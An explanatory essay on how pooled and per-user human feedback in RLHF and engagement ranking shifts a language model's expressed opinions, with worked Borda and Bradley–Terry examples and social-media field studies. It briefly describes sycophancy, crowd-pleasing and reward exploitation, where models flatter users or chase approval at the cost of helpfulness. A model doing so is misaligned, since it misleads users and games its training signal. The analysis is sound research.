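# Aggregated and individual human feedback: how each shifts the opinions a language model expresses

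## Whose approval a model is trained on

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a raw model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training answered in two sentences.

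Much of that further training depends on human approval. People indicate which replies they like, and the developer adjusts the model to produce similar ones. This shapes tone and format, and can also shape opinions. If the people judging tend to reward one answer to a question about taxes or immigration, the model will tend to give that answer.

It matters who gives the feedback and what they are approving of. The feedback might come from one person rating a reply to her own question in a private chat, or from a hundred thousand readers scrolling past a public post. Developers call both "human feedback", but there is little reason to expect them to affect a model in the same way. Opinion drift here means a change, caused by training on feedback, in the positions a model expresses or the tone in which it expresses them.

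### From a judgment to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters compare possible replies. Second, the developer merges the judgments where several people have judged the same reply. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, which can then score any reply. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to train the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often.

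The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two replies to one prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. Say the prompt asks whether a city should cap rents, and the rater picks reply A over reply B. The reward model, usually a language model altered to output a number instead of a word, scores both replies, and training adjusts it to raise A's score relative to B's. After many thousands of pairs, it can score replies that no human has read. This makes the method practical, because the language model generates far more text during training than people could rate.

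An influential early case was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine replies at a time. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 preference pairs.

In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates human judgment and the language model can find replies that score well without being good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap in score can shift a large amount of probability from one reply to another. A slight preference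 among raters for one opinion can therefore become a stronger preference in the model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The pairs still record the same people's judgments, and Coyne holds that almost all of the analysis of RLHF carries over.

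A developer can pool people's opinions without having them vote on each comparison. Most comparisons in InstructGPT had a single judge because of cost, not the several voting raters that Coyne's second step suggests. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward model combined their conflicting judgments because it had to give each reply one score.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert describes newer training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and AI judges now supply some of the preference data. (The mix at the leading labs is not public, and they still guard their human data as a competitive advantage.) But a program can't check the answer to a question like whether to cap rents, so training on such questions still has to rely on some kind of approval.

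### Four questions about any feedback scheme

InstructGPT's raters mostly judged replies to prompts that customers had typed, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that such a rater may misread what the user wanted. But the rater also has little stake in hearing agreement, less than a user who has just explained her own view. Lambert, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users who need correction or qualification. Splitting the two roles is awkward in a long conversation, though, since somebody has to keep the chat going in real time.

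Paid raters judge every pair of responses in a batch, while users react only when they choose to. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can leave a heart on a message, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about one message in a thousand gets one. The developer has to decide how to interpret the lack of a reaction. A total of likes, shares or clicks ignores it, so 500 likes from 100,000 readers beat 50 likes from 1,000. Dividing by the number of readers reverses that order, but the resulting rate still doesn't distinguish boredom from disgust. A post that 5% of readers love and 60% detest will outscore one that nearly everybody finds sensible but hardly anybody reacts to.

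Developers can combine raters' judgments in several ways. If 60 of 100 raters prefer reply A, the developer can record only that A won, which discards the minority's judgments, or record 60%, which lets the reward model learn that the lead was modest. Coyne finds the first method defensible when raters are estimating an objective fact and the second more fitting when the target is the standards of a divided community. Other schemes add up likes or subtract downvotes from upvotes. If the judgments are instead combined by the reward model, the usual training ranks replies roughly by Borda score, the average share of people who prefer a reply to a randomly drawn alternative.

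If the text a model sees reveals the judge's opinion, training can teach the model to agree with whatever that person believes. The text doesn't need to name the judge; a remark such as "As a landlord, I think rent caps are a disaster" is enough. Without such clues, training can at most teach the model to give one answer that suits the pool of judges as a whole. Raters who judge responses to other people's prompts therefore give the model little to adapt to, because the raters' own politics don't appear in those prompts.

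### Five schemes compared

| Scheme | Who judges | Who stays silent | How judgments combine | What the model can see of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up in a private chat | The person addressed | Nearly everyone | Often one reward model for all users | The user's side of the chat |
| Paid raters | Usually a bystander, sometimes the person chatting | Nobody, within the batch | Single labels, majorities or percentages, then one reward model | Nothing, unless the rater is chatting |
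| Votes on a public leaderboard | The person who wrote the prompt | Visitors who leave without voting | A score for each model, fitted to its wins and losses | The voter's prompt |
| Likes on a public post | Members of an audience | Most readers | Counts, net votes or rates | At most, the community it is writing for |
| A model personalised to one user | The person addressed | That user, much of the time | Little or no pooling across people | That user's history, by design |

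Paid raters are hard to classify because some judge replies in their own conversations with the model, while others judge replies in logged conversations. In early work at Anthropic, crowdworkers talked to the model themselves and chose between two replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful", an instruction no ordinary user receives. Meta used both methods for its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), some annotators judged the final reply in a logged conversation, and others chatted live and judged each turn. The annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. Signals from real users, such as thumbs-ups, played a supporting role because they remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

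On the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports some 240,000 votes from about 90,000 self-selected users by January 2024. The votes are pooled into a public ranking, but each voter judges replies to their own prompt, which makes their position more private than that of someone answering an opinion poll.

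Votes on the site also show that some judgments can be pooled more reliably than others. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. Voters' standards for a good answer changed, even though their comparisons between models stayed consistent. A thumbs-up is also an absolute verdict, so thumbs-ups from different years may reflect different standards.

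Likes on public posts are audience feedback, pooled from people who judge a message made for all of them. Researchers have been turning forum votes into preference pairs for years. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a dataset of 385,000 Reddit pairs in which the preferred comment outscored the other despite being posted later. In *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team built about 15 million pairs from net votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange and used the resulting preference model in the company's own RLHF.

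Scores based on forum votes can also include the approval of the person who asked the question. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) scored each answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounding it, and adding a point if the asker had accepted the answer. Acceptance therefore counted about as much as doubling the upvotes, so an accepted answer with 7 upvotes tied with an unaccepted one with 15.

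*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model trained on the click-through rates of past advertisements, so that thousands of viewers in effect rated each text. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, AdLlama raised click-through rates by 6.7% over a model trained to imitate good ads. The trial shows that audience reactions can steer a deployed model, though it tested advertising rather than political argument.

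Personalisation, by contrast, adapts a model's replies to information about the individual user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) surveys the methods, which include compact numerical profiles of each user, reward models with a user-specific part, and placing a user's history in the prompt. The argument for personalisation is that a single reward signal serves an "average user" who may not exist. Gârbacea grants that personalised models risk filter bubbles and manipulation, but considers these risks manageable within fixed safety limits.

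### Why a million thumbs-ups are not an audience

Single-user approval is a person's judgment of a reply addressed to that person. Pooling many such judgments does not turn them into the opinion of the public. Han and colleagues trained a single reward model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot, a tenth of them with hearts. Each example included the user's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and every heart came from the user the reply addressed.

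In an invented example, a million people ask a chatbot whether their city should cap rents, and 600,000 favour a cap while 400,000 oppose it. Each person states their view first and gives a thumbs-up if and only if the reply agrees with it. A model that always says yes gets 600,000 thumbs-ups, one that always says no gets 400,000, and one that agrees with whoever is asking gets a million.

If the model instead writes one public post for the same million people, it can no longer agree with each reader, because both camps see the same text. A plain yes would get 600,000 likes, more than a plain no. The people and their opinions are the same as in the private chats, but the public post rewards agreement with the majority rather than with each individual.

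The example is crude. People give a thumbs-up for many reasons besides agreement, and many never reveal what they think. If nobody revealed their opinion and the model had no other clues to it, always saying yes would also be the best policy in the private chats. The difference depends both on the person who gets the answer rating it and on the model having evidence of what that person believes.

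### Where opinions can drift

Suppose a landlord who opposes rent caps asks the model about them, in the same city where 60% of people favour them. Training on feedback could move the model's answer in any of four directions.

- Toward the addressee, meaning whatever the person asking seems to believe: "You're right, a cap would only make the shortage worse."
- Toward the middle, where few people strongly object: "Rent caps help some tenants and carry some costs, so a lot depends on local conditions."
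- Toward the majority, meaning the position most of the judges hold, whoever happens to ask: "Yes, the city should cap rents."
- Toward the extreme, past what most of the judges would endorse: "Freeze every rent today and seize the buildings of any landlord who complains."

Critics of pooling sometimes fail to distinguish compromise from majority preference. Gârbacea argues that aggregation yields replies that partly satisfy everyone, and also that if 60% of raters prefer directness and 40% prefer caveats, the model will become direct. Both can happen, but they are different outcomes. A compromise can win only if raters see one, and a method that rewards broad acceptability will favour it more than a method that counts first choices.

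An extreme answer also differs from a polarised set of answers. A chatbot that mildly opposes rent caps when talking to landlords and mildly supports them when talking to tenants gives answers that split into two camps, though none is extreme. If every chatbot on the market called for seizing buildings, their answers would be extreme but uniform. The same distinction applies to a set of models, each trained on a different community.

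All of this is separate from crowd-pleasing, which means gaining approval through tone, length, flattery or format rather than better content. Crowd-pleasing doesn't require a model to change its position on anything. In a study by Han and colleagues, the version of the model trained hardest on hearts from users received 28% more of them, a rise from about 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Its replies became more cheerful, but their length barely changed. It also said "bye" about four times as often, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and its helpfulness scores fell by 16%.

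Developers can screen out some of these habits without changing the opinions a model expresses. Nie and colleagues filtered out preference pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, and Jiang and colleagues penalised AdLlama for long text. A change in tone counts as opinion drift when it alters how strongly the model states a position, as when "the city should consider a cap" becomes "only a fool would oppose a cap". If the model tells the landlord "What a thoughtful question! Yes, the city should cap rents!", it flatters him without shifting its position toward his.

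## What the mathematics of pooling predicts

A reward model has to give each reply a single score, even when its raters disagree. The standard formula for calculating that score comes from the study of tournaments. Mathematicians understand it well enough to predict which opinions will score highest when many people's judgments are pooled.

Suppose 100 people judge three replies to the question of whether their city should cap rents. Reply L supports a cap, reply R opposes one, and reply M proposes limiting only the steepest increases. The people fall into three groups:

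- 40 rank L first, M second and R last.
- 35 rank R first, M second and L last.
- 25 rank M first, L second and R last.

M beats L 60 to 40 in a direct comparison, because R's supporters prefer M to L. M and L each beat R 65 to 35.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every reply has a score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

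P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged.

The developer fits the scores by minimising a loss, which measures how badly the scores predict the raters' choices. Each comparison adds −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) to the loss. This is about 0.05 when the winner's score is 3 higher than the loser's and about 3.05 when it is 3 lower, so training adjusts the scores most strongly where they are badly wrong.

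This works well when replies differ in quality and raters perceive that quality imperfectly, but less well when people want different things. In the rent example, 60% prefer M to L and 65% prefer M to R. Under the formula, those two figures imply that 55% prefer L to R, but the true share is 65%, so no set of scores can match all three results.

The best available fit gives M a score of 0.35, L 0.07 and R −0.41. These scores predict that M beats L with 57% of the vote (actually 60%), M beats R with 68% (actually 65%) and L beats R with 62% (actually 65%). Each prediction is off by about three points, but M's two predicted vote shares average 62.5%, the same as its two actual shares, and the averages for L and R also match.

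### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

That average is the Borda score. It is 0.625 for M, 0.525 for L and 0.35 for R, so the middle reply wins. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a fitted reward model ranks replies by Borda score whenever raters differ in ways the model can't observe. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace its central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. When every pair comes up equally often, the argument has four steps.

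1. Take two replies, A and B. Let p be the share of people who prefer A, and let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). On average, a comparison of the two adds −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)) to the loss.
2. If A's score rises slightly, this amount changes at the rate σ(d) − p. That is the share of people the model expects to prefer A, minus the share who really do.
3. At the lowest possible loss, a slight change in A's score must make no difference, so these rates must sum to zero across all of A's opponents. A's average predicted share therefore equals its average real share, which is its Borda score.
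4. A reply with score t has a total predicted share of f(t), the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over every reply z. (Counting the reply against itself adds one half to everyone's total.) Every term grows as t grows, so f does too. A reply with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

The proof makes three idealised assumptions: the true share for every pair is known, which would require unlimited data; every rater is equally likely to judge any pair; and each reply's score can vary independently of the others. The theorem covers one prompt at a time, so if landlords judge the replies to prompts that identify the writer as a landlord, their preferences decide the ranking for those prompts.

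Real reward models violate the assumption of independent scores because they compute every score from the same parameters. Suppose a reward model could detect only length. If raters usually preferred longer replies, it would learn to score longer replies higher, and it would then misrank any pair in which every rater preferred the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that the same failure can occur in models that score replies by a weighted sum of many features. So although the training objective tends toward the Borda ranking, a particular reward model may follow that ranking only loosely.

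### Why acceptable replies beat divisive ones

M is the first choice of only 25 people, but nobody ranks it last. L is last for 35 people and R for 65. A reply gains Borda score each time someone prefers it to an alternative, so being everybody's second choice adds up to a lot of points. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that a chatbot can end up sounding like "the safe average" because of its loss function, even without safety training that tells it to be cautious.

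The calculation doesn't require M to be a good compromise. An evasive answer that gives both camps little to object to would do just as well if they ranked it second. It would lose if they ranked it last, so the theorem predicts bland answers only where raters tolerate them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. All judges valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options of 0.8 or more, half the judges doubled the number and half assigned a value of zero. The average value therefore rises steadily through 0.8, but the Borda score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at that point because half the judges put the option at the bottom. The fitted scores followed the Borda score, not the average value.

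The drop occurs because the judges disagree only about options above 0.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if opinions vary in the same way around every option, the fitted ranking normally agrees with the ranking by average value. Pooling thus penalises a reply for being more divisive than its competitors. If all the available replies on abortion were equally divisive, for example, none would be penalised for divisiveness.

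Borda scores also don't reflect how much people care. Each person adds to a reply's score only the share of other replies they like less, so a tenant who will lose her home without a rent cap counts for no more than someone with a faint preference for one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot where 80% of users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, although the information matters far more to the other 20%. The researchers acknowledge that taking strength of preference into account could instead give influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

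Suppose each rater compares only one pair of replies, and the votes split evenly. The raters may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer the first reply and half the second. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that one comparison per person can't distinguish these populations, however many people take part, but that two per person can under mild conditions.

The scheme also gives raters a reason to lie. If 25 of L's 40 supporters falsely claim to prefer R to M, M's Borda score falls from 0.625 to 0.5, and L wins with 0.525. But if all 40 lie, R wins with 0.55, their worst outcome. To succeed, raters must coordinate and have a good estimate of how others will vote. A hired rater who sees scattered comparisons has little chance to do this, but an organised group voting on a public site might.

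### When the majority vote comes first

The theorem assumes that the reward model learns from the full split of opinion. If the developer records only the winner of each comparison, as often happens, M's 60–40 win over L enters the data as a plain win. The average share that a reply receives is then the proportion of its contests that it wins. Ranking replies by the number of majority contests they win is known as the Copeland rule. (With these all-or-nothing labels the best-fitting scores can grow without limit, but a small penalty on large scores keeps them finite and preserves the order.)

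In the original population the two rules agree. M wins both its contests, L wins one and R wins none. But suppose opinion shifts:

- 55 people now rank L first, M second and R last.
- 30 rank R first, M second and L last.
- 15 rank M first, R second and L last.

L is now the first choice of a majority and beats each rival by 55 to 45, so it wins under Copeland. M beats R by 70 to 30, which lifts its Borda score to 0.575, ahead of L's 0.55. The same opinions would thus produce a model that favours the cap if the developer recorded majorities, but the compromise if the developer recorded every vote.

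Researchers have disagreed about whether the Copeland or Borda rule better describes ordinary RLHF. Swamy and colleagues, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), compared reward-model training to picking Copeland winners and pointed out that several replies often tie for winner. The Borda theorem describes RLHF more exactly when the data show how evaluators split on each comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that limits the theorem's scope, showing that RLHF respects majority preferences between pairs if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

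In practice, each comparison often gets only one label, as in InstructGPT. But a reward model generalises across thousands of similar comparisons. If 60 raters prefer a compromise to a firm yes in 60 different conversations, and 40 others prefer the firm yes in 40 more, the model may average over them much as it would over 100 votes on one pair. Real training probably falls somewhere between the two rules, and the mathematics alone can't determine where.

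### Which replies are available to compare

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it depends on which opponents are included. In the shifted population, L beats M by 55 to 45 when they are the only options, but M wins when R is added, even though R loses to both and nobody has changed their mind about L or M. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, construct a similar reversal with five people and three colours. Three of the five like blue best, and blue would win without green, but red wins on Borda because everyone prefers it to green.

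In RLHF, the alternatives usually come from the language model, which writes several replies to each prompt. Whether a compromise looks good can then depend on how often the model also writes a reply that most people dislike, though the developer may never have thought of this as a political choice.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem. A language model can easily write three replies that all support a rent cap in slightly different words. Suppose raters in the shifted population are evenly split between the three versions of L. Each version then has a Borda score of 0.525 and M has 0.5125, so the cap wins again. The extra versions lower M's score because M loses to L in a direct comparison and is now compared with it three times. Three versions of R would have raised M's score, because M easily beats R.

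Duplicates can change some rankings but not others. They matter when each of two replies does better than the other against some opponent. In the original population, M beats L and does exactly as well as L against R, so no number of paraphrases can put L ahead of M.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), proved that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicate replies, and proposed giving less weight to replies that closely resemble others. When they trained neural networks on data with near-copies, the standard method's scores shifted significantly more than the weighted method's. The correction requires a measure of how similar two replies are, and Halpern and colleagues point out that someone has to choose it. "Cap all rents" and "cap rents in large buildings" might count as the same answer under one measure and different answers under another.

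### How optimisation magnifies a lead

How much RLHF exaggerates a lead in score depends on the penalty for straying from the starting model. That penalty is 1/β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the result is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(β r(y))

Here π_base(y) is the probability that the starting model writes reply y, π(y) is the probability after training, and ∝ means "proportional to". A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

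Return to the original 100 people, and suppose the prompt demands a yes or a no, so that only L and R are available. L wins by 65 to 35, which corresponds to a reward gap of log(65/35), or 0.62. If the starting model wrote L and R equally often, the trained model writes them in the ratio (65/35) to the power β:

| β | Share of outputs supporting the cap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 96% |
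| 10 | 99.8% |

At β = 1 the outputs happen to match the population, but at β = 5 the view held by 35% of people appears in about 4% of outputs. The last step alone turned a majority into near-unanimity, since the raters didn't become more certain and the reward model recorded their division correctly. Researchers call extreme narrowing of this kind "preference collapse".

When a compromise reply is available, optimisation magnifies it in the same way. If the model starts out equally likely to give each of the three replies and β = 5, it ends up giving M about 79% of the time, L about 20% and R under 2%. The same raters can therefore push a model toward the middle or toward the majority, depending on whether a middle reply is available.

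The table also assumes that the starting model writes L and R equally often. If it wrote R nine times as often as L, training at β = 5 would raise L's share from 10% to 71%, not 96%. The reward determines which replies gain most relative to their starting rates, but the starting model still influences which reply is most common at the end. Real training also stops before it reaches the theoretical optimum, and β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. The table therefore shows the mechanism, not the size of the effect in any actual chatbot.

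Magnification also applies to leads that arise by chance. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe three people who, by majority, prefer red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. All three colours have the same Borda score, but the randomness of training will leave one of them slightly ahead. A chance lead of 0.1 gives that colour 45% of outputs at β = 5 and 79% at β = 20, instead of a third. The paper's remedy, a voting method called maximal lotteries, would keep the outputs evenly divided.

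### Counting reactions instead of comparisons

Now suppose the 100 people see the three replies as public posts. Each person either likes their first choice or doesn't react. Supporters of L and R react half the time, and the moderates who favour M react one time in ten.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| Expected likes | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Borda score | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.35 |

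M falls from first place to a distant last. Counting first choices already puts M last, with 25 out of 100, and unequal participation then cuts its share of the total from 25% to about 6%. A model trained to maximise likes would learn that compromise is very unpopular, although 60 of the 100 people prefer it to the leading post.

The same imbalance distorts comparisons less. If the partisans complete half of the comparisons offered to them and the moderates complete one in ten, L and M tie with a Borda score of 0.53 each. Comparisons let R's supporters choose M over L, while a like for R doesn't show which of the other posts they prefer.

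The prediction depends heavily on the assumption that people like only their favourite post. If partisans also liked M about a quarter of the time, roughly half as often as they like their own side's post, M would collect more than 20 likes and overtake L. Reaction counts can therefore favour moderate content if partisans are willing to like it. The arithmetic can't show whether they are, because that depends on how people behave.

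If a chatbot instead gave each person their own favourite, L would go to 40 people, R to 35 and M to 25. Everyone would be satisfied. Of the 100 people, 75 would receive a partisan answer, and only 25 would receive the compromise that pooled comparisons would give to everyone.

### When popularity feeds on itself

In the example above, everyone sees all three posts. On a real platform, likes also determine which posts people see next. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this loop. In the model, people look for news about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their opinions and the available articles both follow bell curves around the truth, with most near it and a few far to either side.

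Users arrive one at a time and see a ranked list of articles. They can tell which side an article takes but not how extreme it is until they click. Most prefer articles from their own side, and all users are more likely to click on articles near the top. After clicking, some users "highlight" the article, which stands for liking or sharing it, but only if the view it expresses is close to their own.

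The crucial assumption is that people with more extreme opinions are more likely to highlight anything at all. In the simplest version of the formula, that probability is zero for someone exactly at the centre, 39% for someone one standard deviation away and 86% for someone two standard deviations away.

A click adds 1 to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η. The platform chooses η and ranks articles by popularity for the next user. In the long run, the clicks on articles at position y are roughly proportional to

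(number of articles at y) × (1 + η × highlights that readers tend to give at y)

When η is zero, clicks follow the supply of articles and cluster around the truth. As η grows, clicks shift toward the articles that attract highlights, which lie some distance from the truth on either side. When Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in simulations, the average distance between the truth and the articles people clicked on rose from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that wants activity has a reason to choose a high η.

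No one in the model tries to mislead anyone, and the articles never change. Moderate articles remain available but sink down the list. A language model trained on reaction counts would also change what is available, by writing more of whatever earned likes. Germano and colleagues leave out this second feedback loop, which could make the drift stronger.

The prediction reverses if moderates participate as much as everyone else. When Germano and colleagues made all users equally likely to highlight, raising η moved clicks toward the truth, since that is where most people are. The distance from the truth fell from 2.4 to 1.7, and the gap between the sides fell from 1.8 to 1.3. They suggest that this case fits film recommendations or restaurant reviews, and cite Facebook data showing that shares of political news cluster at both ends of the spectrum while shares of sport and entertainment don't.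 In this model, popularity ranking amplifies the people who react, whether or not their views are extreme.

In a personalised version, each side had its own ranking, which gave less weight to the other side's clicks and highlights. Personalisation increased engagement and widened the gap between the sides under both patterns of participation. It had almost no effect on average distance from the truth, because it mostly redistributed the same articles between the two sides.

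The mathematics relies on simplifications, including a straight-line relationship between an article's expected popularity and its expected rank. Simulations with 20 articles and 5,000 users supported that approximation. The main results also require opinions to be roughly symmetrical around the truth, and Germano and colleagues caution that large asymmetries may change those results.

### A check against Facebook's 2018 change

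In January 2018 Facebook began giving shares, comments and reactions more weight in its news feed, a change it called "Meaningful Social Interactions". In the model, this corresponds to raising η. Germano and colleagues used opinion surveys from Italy and the United States to test whether political views became more extreme among the people most exposed to the change.

The Italian data cover about 26,600 respondents between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. Afterwards, that share rose by about 5 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among people who didn't. Their affective polarisation, meaning warmth toward their own party and hostility toward others, also increased, by about 0.12 standard deviations. (The article's text puts this at 0.9, which is inconsistent with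 the figures in its own table.)

The American surveys identified Facebook users directly and compared them with users of other social media. In about 11,200 responses from 2016 to 2019, the share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users, depending on the statistical controls. The overall share started at 19%. The smallest estimate was not statistically significant at the usual level.

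These results agree with the model's prediction but test it only loosely. The model predicts which articles people click on, while the surveys measured what people said they believed. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so internet use served as a proxy. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the campaign could have affected internet users differently from everyone else, although the estimates grew slightly when January to March was excluded. Experiments on Facebook in 2020 altered people's feeds without measurably changing their attitudes, which Germano and colleagues attribute partly to the experiments lasting only three months. The 2018 change also reduced the weight of interactions between people who weren't friends. In the model, this form of personalisation widens the gap between the sides even when η stays the same, so the surveys can't separate its effect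 from that of a change in η.

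## Field studies of social media ranking

Since 2023, several research teams have run stronger tests than the surveys around Facebook's 2018 change, by either comparing two feeds for the same person or randomly assigning people to feeds.

An engagement ranking treats a reaction as a sign that the user wants more of the same. Researchers call a preference inferred from behavior in this way a revealed preference, while a stated preference is what people say they want when asked. The two can differ. A tenant might spend ten minutes arguing under a landlord's post about rent caps and later say she would rather not have seen it.

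### What Twitter's ranking added

Hostile posts attract more reactions than others. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news media and politicians, and found that people shared posts about the opposing political side more than posts about their own. But this correlation doesn't show what a ranking algorithm contributes, because people who enjoy hostile posts may follow hostile accounts.

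Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) controlled for this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by comparing two feeds for each user. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed in random order.

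The table gives the average difference between the ranked tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
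| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but liked its political choices less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, so engagement did not match stated preference, particularly on politics. A developer who used engagement to learn which political text people value would therefore get a misleading answer.

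Readers can misjudge an author's anger, but the results were similar when the language model GPT-4 supplied the labels. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study also captured a single moment, and years of ranking could already have changed what people posted and whom they followed, so the chronological feed may not have been a neutral baseline.

### Ranking by what people say they want

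Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's.

Most of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feed had less hostility toward the reader's own camp, but about as much toward the opposing camp as before. People asked for less anger in general but didn't object much to anger at their opponents. Ranking by stated preference could therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly encounter views they already hold.

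The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the pool had contained any. Users' stated preferences were often tied, and Milli and colleagues also tried a version that broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet. This version greatly reduced hostility toward out-groups without giving readers more content from their own side, so the echo-chamber effect isn't inevitable.

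### A feed with less weight for extreme users

Milli and colleagues could observe Twitter's ranking but not alter it. Bluesky, a social network with open code, lets outsiders build their own feeds. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), Brady, Doyle and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed was chronological. Another ranked posts by predicted engagement, starting with the most popular posts on Bluesky and choosing those most similar to posts the user had liked.

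The third feed, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", also started from predicted engagement but adjusted the ranking of posts on politics and social issues. It lowered posts that a classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion, and raised those it rated as constructive. It also lowered posts by "super-posters", users who posted more than five times in 24 hours. Each person's count reset daily, so posting regularly over many days did not by itself trigger the penalty.

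The researchers describe the formula they used in a pilot, before adding the super-poster penalty:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) / (T + C)

Here T is the estimated probability that a rater would call the post toxic, and C is the same for constructive. Taking the logarithm of likes stops a few viral posts from dominating. The adjustment is mild. A post that registers only as toxic and has 1,000 likes ties with a post that registers only as constructive and has about 690. Even so, the toxic share of the top 250 posts fell from 4.3% under engagement ranking to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% rate on Bluesky as a whole. (That is a difference of only about four posts.)

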